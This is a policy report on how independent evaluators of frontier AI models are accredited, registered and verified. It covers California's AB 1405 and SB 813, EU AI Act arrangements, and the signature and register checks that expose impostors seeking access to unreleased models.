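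In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl expects the verifiers to compete on speed and price and do the minimum the government allows. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans, and if one agency hesitated to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant one. The agencies had government approval, but being strict would have lost them business immediately, while any penalty for leniency was years away and never threatened their survival.

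The threat of losing a licence is a partial reply, and accreditation could make it more credible because an accreditor can inspect the work before a disaster. But leniency is hard to see in a witnessed test. Larkfield might try an attack 100 times where a stricter evaluator would try 10,000, and if the standard allows 100, the assessor has no grounds to object. The standard would need to specify how thoroughly an evaluator must look.

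Assigning evaluators at random would stop developers from shopping around for one. Scholl notes that it would also remove the competition that Freedman's plan relies on to improve the science. That loss may be smaller than it sounds, because METR does its risk assessments unpaid, so at least some of the progress does not depend on winning clients. The common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would also take the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

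The same incentive could affect accreditors, since laboratories pay them. UKAS bills for assessment work and expenses, and charges some organisations an annual fee. EU law limits the problem by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body and forbidding these bodies to compete with one another. The United States has several accreditors, and Larkfield could choose among them. If AI developers accepted certificates from any accreditor, the most lenient accreditor might attract the most applicants.

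None of this is impersonation, because the rating agencies were who they claimed to be and everyone knew that the banks paid them. A lenient or incompetent evaluator can do as much damage as a false one, but checking its identity won't help. A front that a developer secretly owned would also be hard to notice in a market where lenient evaluators had made favourable reports normal.

### Whether accreditation shuts out newcomers and critics

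The other objection is that accreditation would protect existing evaluators. There is no direct evidence of this in frontier AI, because nobody yet needs accreditation to work in it. Older systems suggest that cost is a real concern. In a statement on PresseBox, an alliance of German trade associations asked for better funding of DAkkS without fee increases that would disproportionately affect small and medium-sized firms. Larkfield has twelve staff, so losing two of them to paperwork would affect it much more than it would affect Accenture.

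CREST offers new firms a staged route to accreditation. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation*, firms that begin on the lowest step have four years to reach full accreditation, and those on the next step have two. An AI scheme could copy this and give firms less sensitive work until they are fully accredited. It would have to name the steps clearly, or a firm on the first one could pass itself off as fully accredited.

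The accreditation standard, as well as the fees, could disadvantage critics of AI companies. Established evaluators would probably help to write the standard, and might come to regard their own methods as the only competent ones. An academic who found a serious flaw in a public model by an unusual method could then struggle to have the finding taken seriously. UKAS's process includes appeals, but these only help people who could afford to apply and did so.

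The best reply is to require accreditation only where an evaluator wants something ordinary researchers don't have, such as access to an unreleased model or official weight for its report. Anyone could still test a public model and publish the results. But developers might dismiss a critic as "unaccredited", and some journalists and regulators would believe them. A regulator could reduce that risk by asking the developer to reproduce the critic's test before dismissing the results.

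## Registers and legal duties for AI auditors

An evaluator that fails an accreditation assessment, or never applies for one, can usually keep working, but a government can make it illegal to do certain work without registering. California did this for one kind of AI audit in September 2026 with AB 1405, which creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. A companion law, SB 813, creates a higher, voluntary status called "independent verification organization" (IVO). Neither scheme is running yet. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls California the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits.

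### Which audits the register covers

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered AI audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, Chapter 178 of the 2026 statutes.

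Whether Larkfield Labs would have to register depends on what it was hired to do. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer hired Larkfield to check that it was following its framework, Larkfield would be assessing controls that state law requires, so it would probably have to register. If the developer only wanted to know whether a new model could break into a bank's network, Larkfield would be testing the model, not the company's compliance, and probably wouldn't have to register. The hard cases will involve developers that promise outside hacking tests in their frameworks, because the tests are then part of how they comply. The agency can adopt regulations, which may settle the question.

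This is the law's biggest gap for evaluator impersonation, because the evaluators who receive unreleased models with lowered safeguards mostly test capabilities. An impostor seeking such a model could offer a capability test without registering, and the developer could not treat a missing registration number as a warning sign.

Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier, even narrower version of the bill that set minimum standards for audits carried out under a state statute. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) noted that California had not yet enacted any independent auditing requirement for AI, so the register under that version might have opened with nobody required to join it. The enacted definition also covers compliance audits that companies buy voluntarily.

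Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered the agency to move faster. His executive order of 18 September requires it to complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The ban on unregistered auditing still starts in 2029. For about 13 months, the register may be open while honest auditors can lawfully stay off it, so a developer won't be able to tell whether an auditor is an impostor from its absence on the register.

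### What an auditor must tell the state

To register, an auditor gives the agency its business name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any relevant certifications or accreditations, and a description of itself of up to 500 words. It also supplies a standard operating procedure, which must refer to the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate or reliable. It can black out trade secrets. The agency issues the auditor a unique number and publishes it with this information. The auditor has 90 days to report any change that makes the published information materially inaccurate.

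The enacted text does not expressly require the agency to verify an auditor's identity, and auditors do not have to name their owners, directors or funders. A 2025 version of the bill reportedly asked for a legal name and a physical address, which readers could have compared with company records. An address alone is weak evidence because it may belong to a registered office service, but the business contact details in the enacted text might be only an email address and a telephone number. The agency still has time to require more through regulations before the register opens.

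The list of accreditations could also include false ones, because the agency must publish what the auditor declares and the law doesn't require anyone to confirm it. If an impostor claimed accreditation from an accreditor it had invented, the invented name could appear on a Californian government website, and someone who searched for that accreditor would find an official page mentioning it. The agency could avoid this by publishing only accreditations it had confirmed with the accreditor, or by marking the others as unconfirmed.

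Checks would add to the cost of a register that may already be expensive. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. The enacted law caps registration fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees had to cover the lower estimate and 500 auditors registered, each would pay $10,000 a year. With 100 auditors, each would pay $50,000 a year, a noticeable expense for a firm of twelve people. These figures are illustrations, since the bill has changed since the estimate and the state could pay part of the cost.

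### An invented auditor, a copied number and a front

Suppose first that Larkfield is only a website and an email account. Its creator could fill in the form, copy a real auditor's operating procedure and receive a genuine registration number. Nobody tests Larkfield's competence when it registers, so it could show the number to customers before doing any work. The law requires auditors to use competent staff, follow widely recognised standards where appropriate ones exist, and keep the evidence behind each audit for ten years, but the fake Larkfield would break these rules only when it tried to do an audit.

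Someone would then have to complain to the agency, which must give the public a way to report misconduct by registered auditors. The agency may investigate when it receives a report. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, it must give written notice of its reasons and a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem or contest the decision.

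That is fair to an auditor that forgot to update its address, but a fraudster could use that time to find more victims, because the law sets no deadline and gives the agency no express power to suspend a registration in the meantime. The law also does not require the agency to tell the public that a complaint is pending. However, the agency decides how the notice procedure works, so it could set a short deadline when it suspects fraud.

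Now suppose Larkfield is real and registered, and an impostor uses its number. This would be easy, because the agency publishes the number and Larkfield must display it conspicuously on any advertisement for covered audits. A customer who looked up the number would find a genuine entry, as happens with clone firms in finance.

AB 1405 offers little protection against impostors. An impostor who advertised covered audits would break the ban on unregistered auditing, but the provisions on misconduct reports, investigation and removal all refer to registered auditors. The law sets no fine for unregistered auditing, so punishment would have to come from other laws. An impostor who offered only a capability test might not break AB 1405 at all.

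The complaint could even harm the real Larkfield. A victim who knew only the number would report Larkfield, and the agency must keep misconduct reports for as long as the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward. Larkfield could explain what had happened, but it would be better if the agency accepted impersonation reports separately from misconduct reports.

A front organisation could complete the form truthfully. The law forbids an auditor to conduct a covered audit if it has a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or objectivity. An auditor secretly owned by the developer it audits would plainly break this rule. An auditor secretly owned by the developer's competitor probably would too, since the competitor would benefit from a damaging report. The rule applies less clearly if a foreign government controls Larkfield and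 wants only to copy the model, because Larkfield might then write an objective report.

In each case the violation is hard to detect, so the most useful provision is the one that protects whistleblowers. If an employee has reasonable cause to believe there has been a violation, the auditor may not stop them from reporting it to the attorney general, the labour commissioner or the agency, or retaliate afterwards. A tester who saw an outsider rewriting Larkfield's findings could therefore report it without breaking an enforceable confidentiality agreement. The protection is for employees, so it may not cover contractors, on whom a small evaluator may rely.

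The independence rules do more to address visible conflicts of interest. Auditors may not assess their own work, their staff may not negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing, and anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit may not audit it within a year of leaving the company. Auditors may accept reasonable payment for the audit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest, but her law still allows those contracts.

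### Whether a register without standards does harm

The agency's website must state prominently that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state. This disclaimer is accurate and will help visitors to the website. But Larkfield must put its registration number in its advertisements and need not include the disclaimer. A customer who sees "California registered AI auditor" above an official-looking number may assume that the state has examined Larkfield, when the state may only have received a form.

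The California Chamber of Commerce reportedly made a similar objection, that a register without standards would breed distrust. A search found no first-hand record of the Chamber's testimony. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025) confirms that witnesses disagreed at a hearing in July 2025, but it is an AI-written summary and carries a warning that it may contain errors. Another trade group, the Business Software Alliance, sent legislators a letter of concern pointing out that the auditing industry was still developing and that audits were costly, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*.

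Supporters think registration builds trust. Shea Brown, head of the auditing firm BABL AI, testified that the bill would build trust by setting clear criteria for independence, transparency and professional conduct. His firm would probably gain from rules that made auditing look more respectable, but the argument has some merit. At present a customer has no official place to complain about an AI auditor, and no statute requires the auditor to describe the limits of its work. AB 1405 requires every covered audit report to include its scope, its limitations, any important gaps in the evidence or access, and a signed statement that the audit followed the law, so a customer could at least see whether the auditor had been allowed to examine the model.

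The two sides are partly talking about different things. The enacted law has fairly detailed standards for auditors' conduct but very few for their testing. It requires them to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but hardly any exist for frontier models. The Chamber's worry therefore seems strongest for the audits readers are least able to judge. It would be weaker if the register clearly showed which facts the agency had checked.

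### What SB 813 adds

Under the enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency can designate an auditor as an IVO for its demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and identifying suitable methods. An applicant must describe its qualifications, benchmarks and methods, and supply any documents the agency needs to verify the application. AB 1405 has no such requirement for ordinary registration, so an invented Larkfield would have a harder time becoming an IVO than getting a registration number.

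When it sets the criteria for designation, the agency must consider whether applicants have skilled staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may take market-rate payment from those companies as long as the payment does not depend on the result. No criterion specifically covers an evaluator whose hidden owner is a foreign government or a rival of the assessed company.

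The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. It must consider factors including false statements in the application or audit reports, conflicts of interest, and cybersecurity lapses. The cybersecurity factor would let it act against a genuine evaluator that kept losing its login keys. Suspension is useful because the agency could stop an IVO from claiming the status during an investigation. The version of the bill that an Assembly committee considered in July 2026 would have created a state commission to write safety standards and set procedures for suspending ordinary auditors too. Legislators dropped the commission, and the enacted law's suspension procedures apply only to IVOs.

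IVOs must report changes in their governance policies and in funding that bears on their independence, but only once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. If a new funder took control of Larkfield in its second month as an IVO, the agency might not learn of it until the following year. The FCC gives its laboratories 30 days to report changes. California's agency could shorten the wait by making prompt notice a condition of designation, if its power to set criteria extends that far.

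SB 813 also does not expressly require the agency to publish a list of IVOs. The agency must publish its requirements and criteria, and it will presumably publish the names too, since a designation nobody can look up would be little use. Until it does, a fraudster could claim to be an IVO, and a developer would have to write to the agency to check. The law does not specifically prohibit falsely claiming to be an IVO.

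The designation suits Larkfield's work better than the register does because it concerns expertise in assessing a model's risks. Under the law, an IVO also need not conduct compliance audits to register with the agency. However, nobody has to hire an IVO. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The executive order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the application requirements and criteria.

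Developers do have one reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A favourable audit could therefore be worth a lot of money to a developer, which also makes a false one more tempting. But a developer that relied on Larkfield's audit in court would invite the other side's lawyers to demand Larkfield's records and question its director. Lawsuits eventually opened the tobacco companies' files, and one might also expose a front that had survived an accreditor's visit.

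### The recommendations of November 2026

The experts Newsom convened in September were to consider both embedded evaluators and having IVOs verify the safety documents that developers file with the state, according to *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (Random Lengths News, 2026). The state agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) names the four advisers as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

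The report recommends requiring independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. California would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or technical skill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators to developers instead of letting developers choose their own. A month earlier, Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Licensed IVOs would need sufficient access to the models and would give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

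State assignment would be a strong defence against a front that a developer secretly owned, because the developer could no longer pick it. But it would make it easier for a front to steal a model, because developers can now refuse an evaluator they don't trust and might have to admit whichever one the state sent. Every developer would then depend on the state's checks on identity and ownership, and one licensing mistake could give a false evaluator access to several companies in turn. If California adopts the plan, it should let developers object to an assigned evaluator on security grounds and have an official decide quickly whether the objection is genuine.

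Unredacted reports to regulators would also help, because an evaluator that hid a dangerous result from the public would then have to hide it from officials who could compare its findings with another evaluator's. The experts also recommend extending existing protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, who may know as much as anyone about who really runs an evaluator.

None of this is law. The Legislature, which returns on 7 December, would have to pass new bills. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has so far singled out incident reporting and shutdown powers as the measures he wants to enact quickly. Developers may not oppose all of it. Anthropic told CalMatters it was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation.

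### Evaluators under European and other American rules

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes the frontier AI laws enacted in California, Illinois and New York as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If Mondaq is right that California was the first to regulate who may audit AI, then an auditor registration number from Illinois or New York should make a developer suspicious.

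The European Union has three separate arrangements, which someone could easily confuse or pretend to confuse.

| Arrangement | Who uses it | Who judges the evaluator | Would it cover Larkfield's hacking tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 registration | Anyone selling audits of controls needed to comply with Californian law | Nobody, at the time of registration | Probably not |
| SB 813 designation | Auditors that volunteer | California's Government Operations Agency | Probably, if Larkfield applied |
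| Notified bodies under the EU AI Act | Makers of certain high-risk AI systems | A national authority | No |
| Experts under Article 92 of the EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission | Yes |
| External evaluators under the EU code of practice | Developers that have signed the code | The developer | Yes |

Notified bodies face the strictest entry rules of the three. Under the AI Act, an applicant must have legal personality and submit an accreditation certificate or other evidence that it meets the requirements. A national authority assesses the application before notifying the Commission, which gives the body a single identification number and publicly lists it with the activities it may carry out. A notified body must be independent of the provider it assesses and of that provider's competitors, so the Act expressly covers an evaluator controlled by a rival, a case AB 1405 covers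 only by implication.

But notified bodies assess high-risk AI systems, such as some used for biometric identification, and have no general role in testing frontier models. An evaluator that cited its notified-body number to get an unreleased model would be using a genuine status outside its scope, as ECM did with masks.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check that the provider is complying with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint experts to do the evaluation, and they must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. It can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses.

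An impostor could exploit the threat of a fine by posing as a Commission-appointed expert. A developer's lawyer who received an urgent letter from such an expert might be afraid to ask questions. The Act provides some protection, because the Commission's request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The developer can ask to see that request and then confirm it with the Commission. If the expert cannot produce the request or objects to the developer contacting the Commission, the developer has good reason to refuse.

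The code of practice leaves the choice of evaluator to the developer. Its signatories should use evaluators that have significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect confidential information. The code does not require registration or accreditation, and its criteria barely address who owns the evaluator. A signatory may go without an outside evaluator if it has searched for a qualified one and found none, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days. A public call is fairer to newcomers than recruiting through personal contacts, but it also brings in applications from strangers, any of whom might be an impostor.

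### Legal action against false claims

Ordinary law already covers much of what these schemes leave out. In the United States, someone harmed by a false evaluator might rely on fraud, consumer-protection or trademark law, each with different limits.

To win a civil fraud case, a developer would generally have to prove that the evaluator knowingly made a false statement and meant the developer to rely on it, and that the developer reasonably did so and suffered a loss as a result. An impostor that falsely claimed accreditation and copied a model would probably meet this test. A developer that never checked the register might find it harder to show that its reliance was reasonable, so public registers could raise the standard of care expected of developers. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, such as wire fraud, against someone who lies in electronic communications to obtain money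 or property.

A front like Larkfield is harder to sue, because it may never have made a false statement if nobody asked who owned it. The developer would have to argue that Larkfield concealed something it had a duty to disclose, and a court might not find such a duty between two companies negotiating a contract. If Larkfield has to declare its owners and funders in writing, the developer can sue over a false declaration, especially if the contract makes the declaration a term.

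California's Unfair Competition Law could fill the gap in AB 1405's penalties. It prohibits unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones, so a breach of another statute can support a claim. The attorney general could use it against an unregistered person who sold covered audits and seek a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. That amount would do little to deter someone trying to steal a frontier model, but the total could be large for a business that sent false offers to hundreds of companies. A court could also order the business to stop. Customers who lost money can sue under the law too, but they can generally recover only what they paid, not damages for wider harm. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive claims in commerce.

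Trademark law protects names and symbols. UKAS could sue a certifier that used its mark without permission, and the real Larkfield could sue someone who traded under its name, even before any customer lost money. A bank that relied on the forged report could not normally sue for trademark infringement, because that right belongs to the mark's owner. Trademark law also would not help against an accreditor with an entirely new name, or a front that used its own name.

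All these remedies work best against someone a court can find. An anonymous impostor abroad may ignore a judgment. A front organization may be easier to punish once someone exposes it, since it has staff, contracts and a bank account. But even an urgent injunction takes longer to obtain than a file takes to copy, and a court order can't retrieve model weights that have already spread.

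## How to check that a claim of accreditation is genuine

A court cannot retrieve a copied model, so a developer needs to check an evaluator's claims before granting access. Suppose a developer gets an email from Ruth Calder, who says she is head of testing at Larkfield Labs. She asks for an unreleased model with lowered safeguards, attaches a UKAS accreditation certificate and includes a link to the register entry that confirms it. Everything in the email may be true, but the developer has never dealt with Larkfield, and all the evidence came from the person it is trying to check.

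### From the register to the person

The developer should reach the register by a route Calder did not supply, such as a bookmark from an earlier check or a call to a number it already has. This protects against a counterfeit register like the clone of IAF CertSearch, unless a search engine leads the developer to the clone. A link from another official site is safer than a search result. For instance, ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* directs readers to CertSearch.

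Known addresses go out of date. In January 2026, ILAC's *Launch of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* told people to stop writing to the old IAF and ILAC secretariats and announced a temporary website. In April, Global ACI (2026) introduced another website, a logo and new social media accounts. Someone who had saved the right address in December would have had to replace it twice by spring, and a fraudster could have sent a similar third announcement. The developer can confirm a new address with an accreditor whose address hasn't changed. For example, NATA, Australia's accreditor, carried the April announcement on its site.

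Next, the developer checks the accreditor. UKAS's *Validating Management System Certificates* points out that anyone can set up as an accreditation body, and advises buyers to look for one that has passed peer evaluation for the relevant kind of work. This rules out an accreditor invented to sell certificates. The guide sends readers to IAF's website for the list, but that instruction is now out of date. Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) offers a contract clause that accepts only accreditors in Global ACI's recognition arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". While Germany's membership is unsettled, the developer may also need to name DAkkS, the German accreditor, in the clause.

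The developer then checks the certificate against the register for legal name, accreditation number, scope and current status. Checking only one is risky because fraudsters have copied real accreditation numbers and used names that closely resemble real ones. If UKAS never accredited Larkfield, this comparison exposes the forgery. It also exposes an overstated scope, provided someone reads the schedule and checks whether it covers tests of an AI model. The expiry date is little help because UKAS grants accreditation for four years but can remove it at any time. UKAS (2020) advises buyers to disregard the date when choosing a supplier.

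The developer also has to search the right database. CertCheck and CertSearch cover certified management systems, so they might confirm Larkfield's information security certificate but not its accreditation as a testing laboratory. To check the accreditation, the developer needs the "Who's Accredited?" search on UKAS's site. Someone who searched only CertSearch would find no laboratory accreditation and might wrongly conclude that Larkfield was lying.

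Even if all four points match, Calder could be an impostor who copied Larkfield's details correctly. The developer should call Larkfield on a number from the register. UKAS prints certification bodies' contact details on their schedules of accreditation, and a register of AI evaluators should do the same. A call is better than an email because an intruder may control Larkfield's mailbox. Dialling the real office also guards against an impostor who rings the developer using an AI-cloned voice.

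The developer should ask someone other than Ruth Calder who has authority at Larkfield, such as its director, whether Larkfield made this request, for which project, and from which email address. The director can then confirm in writing who may receive access. These steps catch both an impostor using Calder's name and a real employee acting without permission, whereas checking only that Calder works there would miss both.

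Several weeks may pass before the test starts, so the developer should check for a suspension again on the day it grants access. It should also ask Larkfield to report any suspension during the work.

A front organisation would survive all of this, because nothing in Calder's email would be false.

### How a digital signature works

A telephone call can confirm a request, but it is a poor way to check every page of a report, and a bank may receive dozens of reports from evaluators it has never met. A digital signature lets software do part of the checking. Larkfield creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Only the private key can produce Larkfield's signature, but anyone can check it with the public key.

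The software first reduces the report to a short number called a hash, which changes if even one word of the report changes. It then uses Larkfield's private key to turn the hash into a signature.

A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows the arithmetic. Suppose Larkfield publishes 33 and 3 as its public key and keeps 7 as its private key, and the report's hash is 5. To sign the report, Larkfield raises 5 to the power of 7, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. To check it, a reader raises 14 to the power of 3, which gives 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder, 5, matches the report's hash, so the signature is valid. If a vendor had altered the report and its hash had become 6, the reader would still get 5 from the signature and would see the mismatch.

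Anyone could break this example by factoring 33 into 3 and 11, which is enough to work out the private key. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody has a practical way to recover them from the result with today's computers.

A valid signature does not prove who owns the key. An impostor could create a pair of keys, label the public one "Larkfield Labs" and sign reports that pass verification. The reader needs someone else to vouch that the key belongs to Larkfield. An accreditor could do this by signing a short file that contains Larkfield's legal name, accreditation number and public key. Engineers also call this file a certificate, but it is different from the paper certificate an evaluator displays.

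To check the accreditor's signature, the reader needs the accreditor's public key. A third organisation may have signed a certificate confirming whose key it is, and that organisation's key may be certified in the same way. This chain ends at a root key, which the reader trusts without another signature, usually because it came with the reader's software or appears on a government list. The reader must get the root key independently of Calder, because if she supplied it, she could have created every key in the chain herself, and all the signatures would still verify.

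### Why a copied certificate still verifies

Larkfield has to show its certificate to people, so anyone it deals with can keep a copy. If Calder is an impostor and attaches that copy to her email, the accreditor's signature will verify, because the file is genuine and unaltered. The signature establishes that the accreditor vouched for Larkfield, but not that Calder has anything to do with Larkfield.

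The developer can expose someone posing as Larkfield by generating a long random number and asking her to sign it with the private key that matches the public key in the certificate. Larkfield can do this in a moment, but an impostor who has only the certificate can't. She also can't reuse an old Larkfield signature, because the number is new.

She could still try to relay the challenge by approaching the real Larkfield under some pretext, getting it to sign the number and sending the result back to the developer. The developer can make this harder by adding details to the random number in the message, such as its own name, the model Calder wants, the email address that will receive access and the date. Larkfield's staff would then see what they were approving, if they read the message. Requiring the same key at every login is safer still, because one signature obtained this way wouldn't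 be enough to open the account.

A successful challenge proves only that the presenter can use Larkfield's private key. Anyone who has stolen the key will pass, and so will any employee with access to it. The developer should therefore also call Larkfield.

### Germany's digital accreditation symbol

DAkkS already runs a system of this kind. Its publication *The digital accreditation symbol* describes the system as the first in which a national accreditor gives accredited bodies a digital identity with its own pair of keys. The symbol is an electronic seal, which is an organisation's digital signature, and it contains a machine-readable statement that DAkkS has accredited that organisation.

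*Trust Service Practice Statement (TSPS) of DAkkS* (Kuch and Kirmes, 2023) sets out how a laboratory gets a seal. Suppose Larkfield were German. DAkkS would first confirm that Larkfield was in its database, or entitled to be, and not suspended. It would then post the contract papers to Larkfield's registered office, to test whether anyone can be reached there, and compare the signature on the returned form with the people authorised to sign for Larkfield. For most companies, DAkkS finds those names in the commercial register, where entries depend on a notary who has seen official identity documents. D-Trust, the company that issues the seals, also checks Larkfield's details against public registers. DAkkS staff confirm the accreditation before D-Trust releases the seal.

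An impostor would find this much harder than copying a PDF, and it is fairly cheap for an honest evaluator. According to DAkkS's *FAQ on the digital accreditation symbol*, D-Trust charges 469 euros a year plus tax for each seal, and handling the application costs about 50 euros on average.

Someone who receives a sealed report makes five checks, mostly through software:

1. The signature must match the document. The keys are 4,096 bits long, or more than 1,200 decimal digits.
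2. The seal's certificate must be within its validity period, which is two years at most.
3. D-Trust must not have revoked the certificate by the time Larkfield sealed the report.
4. The chain must lead to D-Trust's root key.
5. The certificate must contain the code for DAkkS accreditation.

The fifth check is easy to overlook, but it matters because D-Trust also sells ordinary company seals. A firm that DAkkS had never accredited could buy one, and the seal might pass the other four checks.

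The certificate also contains an accreditation number, such as DAkkS00-DE-PL-19516-01-00. "PL" means a testing laboratory, but the number does not show what the laboratory may test, so the reader must look up the number in DAkkS's database. If DAkkS narrowed Larkfield's scope, the seal would not change. If Larkfield's accreditation covered only office networks, its rules of use would forbid it from sealing an AI report, but the software would not stop it.

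Larkfield's staff would share one key and one PIN. D-Trust sends the key by email and the PIN by text message, and Larkfield decides who can use them. The seal therefore identifies the company but not the employee who applied it. Anyone who stole the key and the PIN could seal false reports until someone noticed.

The symbol also can't help much with Calder's request. DAkkS allows laboratories to use it only on formal results such as test reports and certificates, not on websites, and Kuch and Kirmes limit the key to the same purpose. Larkfield would break the rules if it signed a developer's random challenge with that key. The symbol is better suited to the bank that wants to know whether a report really came from Larkfield.

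The bank's software may not be able to verify the seal, however. Web browsers can't, and some PDF readers report an error until the user updates a list of trusted providers or manually marks the certificate as trustworthy. Marking it manually is risky because a forger could send a false certificate and tell the user to trust it.

DAkkS has also begun to seal its own accreditation certificates digitally. According to DAkkS's *Digital instead of by hand*, a PDF reader will show that all signatures on a sealed certificate are valid. In most cases, a laboratory no longer has to return its old certificate when its scope changes. A certificate issued before a reduction in scope could therefore still carry a valid seal, so anyone checking a certificate also needs the database to confirm the current scope.

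### Whether a database can stop forgery

In its warning about the CertSearch clone, however, DAkkS calls the web database outdated technology and argues that a database "cannot protect the certificates from forgery". DAkkS was promoting the symbol as the alternative, but its argument has some merit. Suppose Larkfield reports that a model attacked three outside machines, and the vendor changes "three" to "no" before passing the report to a bank. A broken seal would reveal the change, but a register would only confirm Larkfield's name, number, scope and status, which would all be correct.

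But a seal only protects the documents that have one. German laboratories can choose whether to use the symbol, so a forger can send an unsealed report. The bank can't treat the missing seal as proof of fraud unless it knows that Larkfield seals all its reports.

If a database of certificates is complete, a company's absence from it is evidence that its claim is false. UKAS (2022) requires the management-system certifiers it accredits to supply data on all their certified clients, so a buyer who can't find a company in CertCheck can be confident that it holds no UKAS-accredited management-system certificate. This lets the buyer detect a forgery without examining the document, as long as the certifiers keep their data up to date.

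CertSearch can't support the same conclusion worldwide, partly because DAkkS does not enforce IAF's upload rule on German certifiers. DAkkS argues that publishing a client's details without written consent may breach confidentiality, and it considers some certificates particularly sensitive, including those for information security and for AI management systems. A German AI company with a genuine certificate may therefore be missing from CertSearch for a lawful reason.

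Confidentiality is a reasonable concern because a list of who runs which critical system, and where, could help an attacker. CertSearch reduces this risk by not letting anyone browse. According to IAF CertSearch, a user must already know a company's name or a certificate number, and can make three free searches a day, or 30 free searches with an account.

A central database mainly helps large buyers by letting them check many certificates quickly. Johnston, who runs CertSearch's technical side, writes that a check that once occupied 20 to 30 staff for weeks now takes seconds, because a company connects to one database instead of to each certifier separately. AI developers don't need to check at that scale, because there are only a few dozen evaluators. They mainly need one reliable place to find out who has lost their accreditation and what the others may test.

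Accreditation should use both a database and a seal. DAkkS checks its database before it approves a seal, and refers readers to the database for the scope of the accreditation. A register of AI evaluators could publish each evaluator's public key beside its entry and state whether the evaluator seals all its reports. If it does, a bank could treat a missing seal as a warning sign.

### Verifiable credentials and public logs

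Two other tools could fill gaps that electronic seals leave, although neither has a known record among AI evaluators.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes a web standard for "verifiable credentials", in which an issuer signs a set of claims about a holder, and the holder presents them to a verifier. Here, the accreditor would issue the credential, Larkfield would hold it and the developer would verify it. The credential could include the exact scope of accreditation, which the DAkkS symbol leaves out. Larkfield could also sign each presentation together with the developer's challenge, so a copied credential would be useless on its own.

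Some versions let the holder reveal only part of a credential. Larkfield could show that it is accredited to test language models without disclosing which of its staff the accreditor interviewed. But the standard also permits credentials that aren't tied to a key, and anyone can present a copy of one. The standard also doesn't specify which issuers to trust, so an invented accreditor could issue technically valid credentials. The developer would still need its own list of trusted accreditors.

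A real authority may also sign something false, and a public append-only log addresses this weakness. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued false certificates, including one for Google. Browsers accepted them because DigiNotar was on their list of trusted authorities. Partly in response, engineers built public logs of website certificates, and major browsers now require certificates to appear in them.

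Anyone can read such a log, and its operator can add entries but can't remove or change old ones without being detected. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single hash represents the whole log. Altering any entry would change that final hash. To prove that one certificate is among a million entries, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, one for each round of pairing.

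If someone broke into UKAS's systems and issued an accreditation in Larkfield's name, the signature would verify. The real Larkfield could discover the false entry in a log only if somebody was watching the log. A dishonest log operator could also show different versions to different people, so watchers need to compare the final hashes they receive. For a few dozen evaluators, an accreditor could get most of the benefit of a log by signing the whole register every day and letting universities, developers and journalists keep copies.

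| Tool | Main use | Does it expose a copied certificate? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic seal | Showing who issued a report and whether anyone has changed it | No, without a fresh challenge | The DAkkS version does not contain the scope |
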